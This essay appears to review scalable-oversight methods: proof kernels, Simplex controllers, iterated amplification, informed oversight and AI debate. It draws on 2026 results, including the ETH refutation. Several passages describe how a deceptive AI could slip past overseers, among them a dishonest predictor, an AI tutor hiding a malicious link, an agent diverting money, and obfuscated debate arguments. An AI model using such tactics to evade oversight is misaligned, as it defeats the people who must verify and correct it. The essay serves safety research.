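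In October 2026, AI systems moved a little way in that direction. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2<sup>δ*n*</sup> steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and δ is a fixed positive number. A stronger version concerned conditions with more than three parts. Fortnow had written in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody was likely to disprove assumptions like the stronger one in the near future. On October 26, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it on October 16 with no human input, in 14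 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Both companies also produced Lean proofs.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time from OpenAI's paper. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>.

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, which refutes the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from a fixed power of *n*. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

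The practical effect is smaller still. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

So the refutation lowered the known amount of computation needed, in theory, to find certificates, but didn't change the amount needed to check them. It should make people less sure that finding certificates is harder than checking them, because the hypothesis rested on much the same kind of evidence as the belief that P and NP differ. But an alignment scheme needs the best provers to keep finding proofs that no trusted system can find, not a theorem that the gap exists. That is an observation about present technology, which worst-case results can't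 confirm or refute, because the theorems people want proved may be much easier to prove than the worst cases.

### A simple controller behind a better one

Engineers sometimes add an untrusted part even when the trusted part can do the whole job. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives a small example using Bubblesort, a simple method for putting a list in order, and Quicksort, a faster but more complicated one. Suppose a programmer has verified a Bubblesort program but not a Quicksort program. The programmer can run Quicksort first and pass its output to Bubblesort. If the output is already in order, Bubblesort makes one pass through the list and stops. If Quicksort put some items in the wrong order, Bubblesort corrects them.

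For a million items, Bubblesort alone could need about 500 billion comparisons. Quicksort typically needs a few tens of millions, and the extra pass adds one million. The combination is nearly as fast as Quicksort and orders the list as reliably as Bubblesort, as long as something also stops the Quicksort program from losing or altering items.

Sha's Simplex architecture applies this idea to machines. A complex, unverified controller runs the machine most of the time, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. The designers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine back to safety. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave that set.

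At the chemical factory, an AI controller might run a reactor hot to get more product. The simple controller would run it cooler, with a lower yield, or shut it down. Using the simple controller alone would be safe, but the owners would lose the extra product every day to prevent failures that might happen once a year. Unlike a proof kernel, Simplex doesn't require the untrusted AI controller to justify its choices, because the monitor checks only temperatures and pressures.

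Simplex works only if there is a safe state to return to and enough time to get there. A reactor usually has a safe state, but an AI agent that has just published instructions for making a poison does not, because nobody can take the instructions back. Simplex also depends on the designers' calculation of which states are recoverable. If their model of the reactor leaves out a reaction that happens only on hot days, the monitor may switch too late.

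### Whether the theorem is the right one

Proofs have a similar problem. The kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what people think it means. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about people coding a theorem into it incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one they intended.

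The refutations of October 2026 show how much work this leaves. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker running time than its paper does. Szeider read the formal statement and confirmed, in a note published the day after the announcement, that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that AI models, "not a mechanical check", had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. The Lean proof is valid whoever wrote it, but a reader who wants to know that the printed argument is also right has to trust those models or compare the two versions.

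Comparing statements is usually far less work than comparing proofs, since a theorem that takes a million lines to prove may take a page to state, but it still requires expertise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from the proof of a classic result about random algorithms. One step in the proof is that a computer can quickly carry out a few elementary operations on strings of zeros and ones. Fortnow found this so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier account of the proof, but formalising it in Lean is very complicated. A person checking such a formalisation has to read definitions of things that mathematicians normally take for granted.

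The researchers needed many specifications for the 123 libraries, so they converted existing tests into formal statements. Because the tests check for crashes, the theorems are about crashes. A date-reading library that never crashes but always returns the wrong year could satisfy such a theorem.

An AI system can also write the specification, but then the untrusted part decides what it has to prove. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had a Claude model formalise some of the company's own software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but argue that a run like this doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, they expect the hard part to be choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells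 this service, though their argument doesn't depend on that.

The factory's owners could get a formal proof that the control software never opens two particular valves at once, but not that the plant is "safe enough", because nobody has defined that phrase in a formal language. They could instead list a thousand specific hazards and demand a proof for each. An expert would then have to decide whether the list was complete, and the hot-day reaction that the designer knows about would be missing from it. Even a partial list would be hard to write for most of what people want from AI systems, including good advice or a sound policy.

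### Undecidable questions and required proofs

Gumbau Mezquita, whose argument about overseers appeared earlier, also objects to verification on more basic grounds. One of his premises is Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Safety is one such property. If an instruction to do something dangerous is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program is dangerous only if the original eventually stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore also tell which programs stop, which no general procedure can do.

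He also notes that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these can include statements that a program is safe. He adds that considering only finite machines doesn't provide a universal guarantee either, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no procedure can list every statement that holds for all finite structures.

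These results rule out a checker that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe. A proof kernel instead receives a program with a proof and decides only whether the proof is valid, which it can always do in finite time. The owners can reject any program that arrives without a valid proof. Engineers call this approach proof-carrying code. It is a stricter version of Christiano's advice to reject an unclear program and ask for a plainer one.

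Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can certify one fixed system at one moment. He counts proof-carrying code among several containment methods, each of which gives up generality, speed or exactness. That seems right, and the owners would mainly give up generality. They would reject some safe programs because nobody could find a proof, and they would need a new proof after every change.

Rejecting whatever can't be proved safe seems tolerable for ordinary software. When a bug kept Claude from proving that a library was free of crashes, the bug could be fixed and the proof attempted again. But the same policy would reject every design for the whole factory, good or bad, because without a formal statement of "safe enough" a designer has no theorem to prove.

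## Amplification: building a trusted overseer out of human-sized steps

Without a theorem to prove, the factory owners must rely on human judgement. Amplification tries to extend that judgement to larger questions by dividing them into parts. An engineer who can't tell whether the whole plant is safe might be able to after assistants have each reported on one part of it, and those assistants can have assistants too. The trusted component is then a kind of organisation in which every step is small enough for a person to do.

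### How the cycle works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person can ask separately how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong with it. They can then break the question of usefulness into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks to accept, and Christiano et al. hope a model will learn to make these from how the person makes them.

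The scheme, known as iterated distillation and amplification, repeats two steps:

1. A person takes a hard question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current model, *A*<sub>*n*</sub>, and combines their answers. The person and the copies together form the amplified overseer.
2. Developers train a new model, *A*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, to give the overseer's answer directly, without the subquestions. This step is distillation, and afterwards the person starts again with copies of the new model.

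The starting model can be useless, in which case the first round only teaches *A*<sub>1</sub> to answer what a person can answer alone. If the person always uses two copies of the current model and each new model imitates the group perfectly, *A*<sub>2</sub> does the work of three people, *A*<sub>3</sub> the work of seven, and *A*<sub>*n*</sub> the work of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. The model doesn't have to work the way the group did, because training discards the division into subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole.

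DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search ran the network many times to look ahead and find better ones, and training taught the network to predict what the search would choose. However, Go has rules that determine who won, while the only standard in amplification is the person's own idea of a good answer.

The argument for safety works like a proof by induction. If *A*<sub>*n*</sub> is aligned, a well-meaning person using copies of it should be aligned too, and more capable than any one copy. If training then reproduces that overseer faithfully enough, *A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> is also aligned. For this to hold in every round, amplification must add ability without adding bad aims, distillation must preserve alignment, and the overseer must be able to see what the new model is doing. Christiano calls this last requirement informed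 oversight.

### Why not keep the slow overseer?

The redundancy argument seems to apply easily to the amplified overseer. Unlike a proof kernel, which can't find proofs, this overseer produces training examples by answering the same questions that developers want the new model to answer. In terms of ability, *c* has already reached *g*, so under the component form of the argument, the owners should use the overseer instead of the new model.

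Answering questions with people alone would take too much labour. After twenty rounds with two copies each, the model stands in for 1,048,575 people. If each of them worked for one day, a single answer would take almost 2,900 years of labour. Training avoids most of this, because each example needs only one person and two copies of the latest model. If each round took 1,000 examples, twenty rounds would take 20,000 days of human work, and the finished model could then answer any number of questions. Christiano intended the distilled model, not the slow process, to compete with other AI systems.

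The method form of the argument needs a different answer. Even if training under an overseer can make a model trustworthy, developers can't skip the rounds and train the factory designer that way, because their best overseer at the start is an unaided person, who can't evaluate the factory. Each round raises *c* a little and relies on the model from the round before.

The overseer can also score the new model's attempts instead of showing it what to say, and Christiano and colleagues expected to need this for many important applications. The overseer then needs an ability of only *v*, so it could train a model to do things that the overseer itself couldn't do. But a model trained for high scores will tend to find answers that the overseer wrongly approves of, which is also the problem with ordinary human feedback. A model trained to copy answers has much less opportunity to do this.

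### Informed oversight

Scoring is safe only if the overseer knows enough about what it is scoring, and being more capable than the agent doesn't guarantee this. *Informed oversight*, an article on the Arbital website, gives an example using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the user wants a string of digits produced by applying the function to some input beginning with 111. An AI agent can pick such an input and run the function. An overseer who sees only the resulting string can't tell whether the agent did as asked, even if the overseer is smarter than the agent.

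Here the agent could hand over the input as a certificate. In the article's other example, the user wants a string that does *not* come from any short input beginning with 111. An agent can produce one by choosing digits at random, but a dishonest agent could secretly run the function on such an input and present the result as random. An honest agent has no short evidence that it didn't do this, much as the factory's designer has no short proof that a disaster can't happen.

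One response is to let the overseer examine the agent's reasoning as well as its output. Christiano has suggested training a model that shares most of its internal machinery with the agent to explain the agent's actions. He thinks the overseer needs to know every relevant fact the agent knows, but doesn't need to understand everything about how the agent works. At the factory, those facts would include the hot-day reaction. Research on eliciting latent knowledge later studied this problem directly, but nobody has shown how to get such facts out of a model reliably.

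Even a well-informed overseer will see only a sample of what the new model does, so a model could behave well on every sampled question and terribly on a rare one. Christiano plans to address this by training for the worst case. Developers can search for inputs that would make the model misbehave, try to prove that it won't, or look inside it for signs that it might. The amplified overseer can do the searching, and it doesn't have to be reliable every time. If it botches one test in ten, the developers lose a tenth of their tests, which is much less serious than a model that fails catastrophically on a tenth of its inputs. This works only if the tests can find the failure, and they might all miss a fault that appears only after some secret signal.

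### The 2018 exchange

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of amplification is still the most thorough, and Christiano replied to it point by point. Much of the critique concerns imitation. Yudkowsky liked the idea that an exact copy of a decent person would be just as decent, but he thought exact copying was harder than the tasks people wanted done. Writing a program that plays Go so much like a particular old master that scholars can't tell the difference is harder than writing one that beats him. Similarly, a human is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

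If he is right, an exact imitator needs an ability above *g*, and people would have to trust a system more capable than the one they wanted help with. Christiano agreed completely. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it.

That left the question of how imperfect the copy could be. Yudkowsky would have been fairly happy with an imitator exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever, but not with one that merely fooled human judges, because it could differ from Christiano in any way the judges couldn't detect.

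He called the resulting problem "X and only X". As with the Instagram-like site, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. Training can reward solving the cube, but nobody knows how to write a reward for doing nothing else.

Christiano's answer was informed oversight together with worst-case training. An overseer with insight into the model's thinking should be able to tell when the model has chosen an action for a hidden effect. He granted that both were hard problems, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. The objection stands until somebody solves both problems, but it isn't specific to amplification. Christiano pointed out that most of these difficulties would also affect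 the alternatives.

Yudkowsky also worried about the imitator itself. If it is an untrusted and very capable AI, somebody has to check that it is predicting people honestly. He remembered Christiano describing a way to do this, which was to train a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and to compare them with real people whenever they disagreed. A dishonest predictor that wants to slip in a harmful message must reserve some probability for that message. If it reserves one millionth, it gives real human answers slightly too little probability, and each comparison with a real person multiplies its credibility, relative to an honest predictor, by 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>. After *N* comparisons the factor is

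(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*N*/1,000,000</sup>.

A million comparisons reduce its credibility only to about 37% of what it was, and seven million reduce it to about a thousandth. Yudkowsky thought it would take 14 million to beat a field of a million predictors, some of which would get lucky, and he suspected that the developers might need that many for each bad predictor. Each comparison takes a person a day of thought, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years.

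Christiano expected that, under plausible assumptions, a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor would be enough. By then he had largely given up on the idea anyway, because a million predictors might not include an honest one. Without it, the scheme avoids the overhead that Yudkowsky had calculated, but it also loses one of the ways Christiano had hoped to make models reliable, so it has to rely more on informed oversight and worst-case training.

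### Aligned parts and an unaligned whole

Yudkowsky's most lasting objection would apply even if every copy were perfect. He asked readers to imagine many moral, fairly bright assistants who each work for one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the rate at which slopes change, without writing out the enormous table of numbers this would normally require. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would help someone without calculus understand the method well enough to use it in a design.

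A group of such assistants could produce the method by following instructions they don't understand, passing symbols to each other like the parts of a computer. But their good intentions would then have no effect, because an assistant who doesn't know what the method is can't tell whether the group is using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky borrowed the point from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules. The man's answers can't reflect his own taste in restaurants, because he doesn't know when he is ordering food.

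Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores well by some standard other than the one people intended. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimise in this way, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents can together carry out an unaligned search, and that amplification works only if ability can grow without such a search. He also accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected even people with short working days to reach good enough answers eventually.

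Another critic of the scheme described how such a search could begin without anybody intending it. The person might send a question to many copies of the model and stop as soon as one returns a plan that looks good. Distillation would then train the next model to produce plans that please the person quickly. After a few rounds, the copies might be very good at pleasing the person without being much better at planning. The person would have trouble noticing this because they rely on the same copies to summarise the evidence. Changing how the person chooses between plans can fix this flaw, but the critic found it after only a short time and doubted that fixing flaws one by one would give much assurance.

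This critic also raised a version of the redundancy argument, calling it the least certain of the objections. If people could solve the problems that amplification leaves open, such as working out what humans really want, they could use the solution to build a safe AI directly and would not need amplification. One reply is that Christiano's models only need to try to be helpful and keep the user in control, which may be easier to learn than a full account of human values and may survive small errors better. The critic also suggested stopping after perhaps ten rounds and using the resulting model to help with the remaining problems, which would make the scheme worth building even if it never scaled further.

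### Whether copying keeps good behaviour

Recent experiments bear on the distillation step, though none tests the whole scheme. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a noticeable trait, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. A model judge scored each generation for the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification of the trait.

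When each generation started from the same original model and learned only by copying, traits mostly stayed level or faded. Traits were amplified in 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from documents. With enough training examples, a trait could last for at least 20 generations. When the researchers instead kept training a single model to prefer its own latest answers over the original model's, traits often grew round after round, sometimes to an extreme.

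Fading is good news for a developer worried about bad traits, but amplification also needs good traits to survive, and these experiments give mixed evidence on whether they do. In one set of runs, a trait that grew with 24 initial examples almost vanished by the sixth round with 26. The traits were also easy to see. Honesty about a subtle flaw in a reactor is harder to score than a cheerful belief in luck, and a slight loss of it might go unnoticed for several rounds. Still, the difference between copying and repeated preference training is some reason to have the overseer demonstrate answers where it can.

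### Whether hard questions split

Christiano thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky about Hessian-free optimisation was really about whether people can divide hard thinking into small pieces, and he hoped experiments would settle it. He and his colleagues tested the training cycle on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to compute where an item ends up after a fixed shuffling rule is applied up to 63 times. To find the item's position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, and then where an item starting there ends up after 20 more.

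The models learned to solve all five almost as fast as models trained on correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of examples of answers. But a short program did the splitting, and the researchers wrote that the results give no evidence about whether people can split real problems. Errors also built up in the experiments, because each model was a little less accurate than the overseer it copied, and each overseer needed several correct answers from the model to get one answer right.

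The non-profit Ought studied the human side in the following years under the name factored cognition, with people who each saw only a small part of a larger problem. A 2022 Anthropic study used another approach, sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who mark the results. Non-experts who could talk to an unreliable model did better than the model alone or non-experts without it. This was encouraging, but the participants were talking with a model and did not have to divide the work. More recent experiments come closer to what amplification requires.

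Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with the build-up of errors. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave every move to a separate call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and the wrong calls all agree with each other, the chance that the vote goes the right way is

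1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>3</sup>).

With one error in a thousand calls, an unchecked run of a million moves is practically certain to fail. Voting reduces the chance of failure anywhere in the run to about one in a thousand, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that asking again gives a fresh chance of a right answer. Meyerson and colleagues discarded overlong and badly formatted replies partly because these tended to go wrong on the same moves. Voting would give little protection against copies of a model that shared a blind spot, let alone copies that were cooperating against the user. The researchers also told every agent the winning strategy, to test execution separately from insight. So weak workers can carry out an enormous plan without error when somebody supplies it, but this is not much help to Yudkowsky's assistants,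 who have to come up with the plan themselves.

How well a task splits depends largely on how much the workers need to tell each other. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) treats one set of search tasks as highly decomposable because their workers need to share little. A model divides each task into three parts, by category or period for example, and joining the tables from each part gives the final answer. Some parts of the factory question split this easily, such as checking the pressure rating of each pipe. The hot-day reaction doesn't, because it depends on the mixture, the cooling system and the weather together, and three assistants who looked at one each might all report that nothing was wrong.

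In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), Cai, Zhao and Li tested which roles in a divided system most need a capable model. A main agent split questions that require several linked facts, other agents searched for the facts, and a fixed model wrote the answer. This division raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points over a single agent, across six model sizes. When the researchers varied the size of the model in one role at a time, a more capable main agent added about 11 points, while more capable searchers added only about 2.6. With some extra training, a very small searcher did as well as a leading model.

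This partly supports Christiano. Weak workers were good enough once somebody had asked them the right questions, at least when the original question was built out of separate facts. But in amplification the trusted part is whoever divides the question, and the results suggest that dividing takes most of the ability. If splitting the factory question well takes nearly as much ability as designing the factory, then *v* is close to *g* for the trusted part, and the scheme is useful only in a narrow range. Earlier models can widen that range if they are good at suggesting subquestions and the person can recognise a good suggestion.

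Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested division with people in the loop. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered the ones it felt sure of. It passed the rest to people recruited online and then put all the answers together. The researchers used it on questions where the model had low confidence, and compared the results on 122 of them with those of unaided people:

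| Type of question | Unaided people | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found by searching | 45% | 55% |
| Long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% |
| Three tests of spotting deception | 17% to 100% | 0% on all three |

The groups are small, and the gain on specialist questions comes from just two correct answers. On the stories, the model did nearly all the subtasks itself, so we can't learn much about people from the improvement there. The failures in science are easier to interpret, because those problems required combining several expert constraints at once and the participants were not experts. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with high confidence, sent none to a person, and still got the final answer wrong.

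The deception results are close to what Yudkowsky warned about. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5 mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. In another test, an agent was quietly moving money to an unauthorised account, and the subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The oversight could fail even if every worker was honest and careful, because nobody had asked them whether the AI was being deceptive.

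A model chose the subquestions here, and a person might have kept them focused on the real question. But amplification can't rely on a person for this indefinitely, since Christiano and colleagues expected to delegate even the choice of subquestions once the models were good enough. When the concern is deception, Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. That would probably help with a known kind of deception. But the research that people most want to supervise this way may have flaws of a kind nobody has thought of, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it unclear whether amplification works at all for such research.

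## Debate: a weak judge and two strong debaters

In the tests where an AI tutor hid a malicious link behind gardening advice, the deception went unnoticed because nobody had a reason to ask about it. In a debate, two AI systems answer the same question and then attack each other's answers in front of a judge, who may know much less than either of them. If one debater hides something, the other has a reason to bring it up, because doing so can win the debate. For example, a rival of the factory's designer could win by pointing out the reaction that happens on hot days.

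Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better (*AI safety via debate*, 2018). They thought debate had an advantage over amplification when finding the right subquestion is too hard for a person, because the opposing debater has to find it instead.

### The game

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and the judge picks the winner based on who said the most useful true things.

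In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she gives up and Bob wins. The judge has to compare two places and understand one fact about passports, but doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution.

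The debate ends when one side doubts that another statement would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. This judge might have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer, Alaska.

A complete answer to the question of where to go on vacation would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and every reply to every point. A debate follows only one path through these arguments. If both debaters are good, each chose the points where they expected to do best, so the result is evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate any of the moves in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end and guess which player is better.

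The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as unproven and in need of testing in each setting.

### What a second debater adds in theory

"AI safety via debate" models the human judge as a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, to study how far debate might extend a judge's abilities. Alone, *H* can answer the questions in P. With certificates from a single untrusted prover, it can also answer those in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly and take a polynomial number of turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

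In symbols, Alice can win a debate about the question *q* if

∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1.

This means Alice can open with a statement *x*<sub>0</sub> and, whatever Bob replies (*x*<sub>1</sub>), answer with a statement *x*<sub>2</sub>, and so on until *H* rules in her favour.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The right answer is 78,498, but Alice claims 78,500. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and *H* only has to check some additions and find out whether that number is prime. For primes of up to 300 digits, the debate would need about 1,000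 splits, while counting them by the best known method would take longer than anyone could wait.

Most theorists also believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but as with P and NP, nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that P and PSPACE differ. If P, NP and PSPACE were equal, a polynomial-time program could in principle settle these questions by itself, and the redundancy argument would hold for judges of this kind. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, since human judges are not programs and real debaters don't play perfectly.

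### Why not just ask the judge, or the honest debater?

If the judge can tell which debater is right, it seems the judge could answer the question alone. And if one of the debaters is honest, people could ask that one instead of holding a debate.

Asking the judge without a debate may not work, because what a judge can tell depends on what the debaters have said. An engineer with an ability of 7 can't check a factory design if checking it takes an ability of 10. But if Bob says that a valve jams when it gets hot, Alice denies it, and they narrow the dispute to a line in the valve's data sheet, settling it might take an ability of only 5. Amplification is meant to raise *c*, the ability of an overseer people can trust, while debate is mostly meant to lower *v*, the ability needed to oversee. The objection still holds for any dispute that doesn't narrow.

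The judge can't just ask the honest debater, because nobody knows in advance which one that is, and at the start of training there may not be one. Alice and Bob are usually two copies of one model. Each is free to choose what to argue for, and they may even give the same answer. Training reinforces whatever wins. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, honest answers should win more often, and the model should learn to give them without anyone first identifying an honest system.

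Irving and colleagues expect that, after training, people will ask the model for its answer and skip the debate. People would then be asking one debater alone, but only because debate had trained it. This also leaves the method form of the redundancy argument with little to offer, because it would have developers train the factory's designer with whatever makes a debater honest, which is debate.

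Researchers have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single person or model argues for an answer and the judge can question them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up several such experiments. When consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. With human consultants, many of the errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that forcing consultants to defend answers they wouldn't have chosen makes consultancy look worse than it might be.

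Training a single model to satisfy a judge has problems even when nobody forces the model to lie. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the model can exploit the judge whenever verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, and using a larger judge or several different ones doesn't solve this. The paper recommends making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. That might work for a mathematics problem, but a judge who had to design a chemical factory before assessing one would need an ability of *g*, and the owners could then use the judge's design instead.

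### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the debate about primes, Bob could always tell which half contained the false count because the theory gives him unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits that a dishonest Alice can exploit.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published a way to find factors that large in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that there are none in the first range, none in the second, and so on. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right and lose the debate. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so better interpretability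 tools couldn't find it by examining her.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Ruling against Alice whenever Bob says there is a flaw somewhere would not help, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. In 2020, researchers who ran debates between people about physics problems found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. Nothing obvious distinguished these from long honest arguments. The researchers concluded that debaters could be relied on to find flaws only if the argument was short enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

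*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) deals with the short arguments. Its rules give the debater arguing for the correct answer the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. For a large software change, they would have to document how and why every part of the code works before anyone had questioned any of it.

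### Letting Bob be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed different rules for robust arguments. They first published these rules in 2025, and a version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem. Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They then debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

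Alice gains or loses in proportion to the size of Bob's error, depending on whether she gets its direction right. She also gets a payment at the start that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and neither debater has any idea which one contains a factor. Bob gives each of her claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one claim and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so the argument no longer helps her. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

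These rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. Her argument must therefore be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If the probability of an error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how sensitive the argument is. She must also be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. If a correct argument is unstable, she loses, so the debate gives no useful answer but also doesn't endorse a false one.

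The theorem has other limits. It guarantees only that Bob can compete with Alice on average over many questions, and his strategy may have to be tailored to hers. The bound on his extra computation contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed advantage may also be tiny. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, it is 1/4,096 on a scale where the final human judgement is worth at most 1. Ordinary noise in training could easily hide an advantage that small.

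*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes some of these limits with a simpler game. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. But if Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, she might be wrong about only one of them, and Bob's chance would be one in 50. In that case, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

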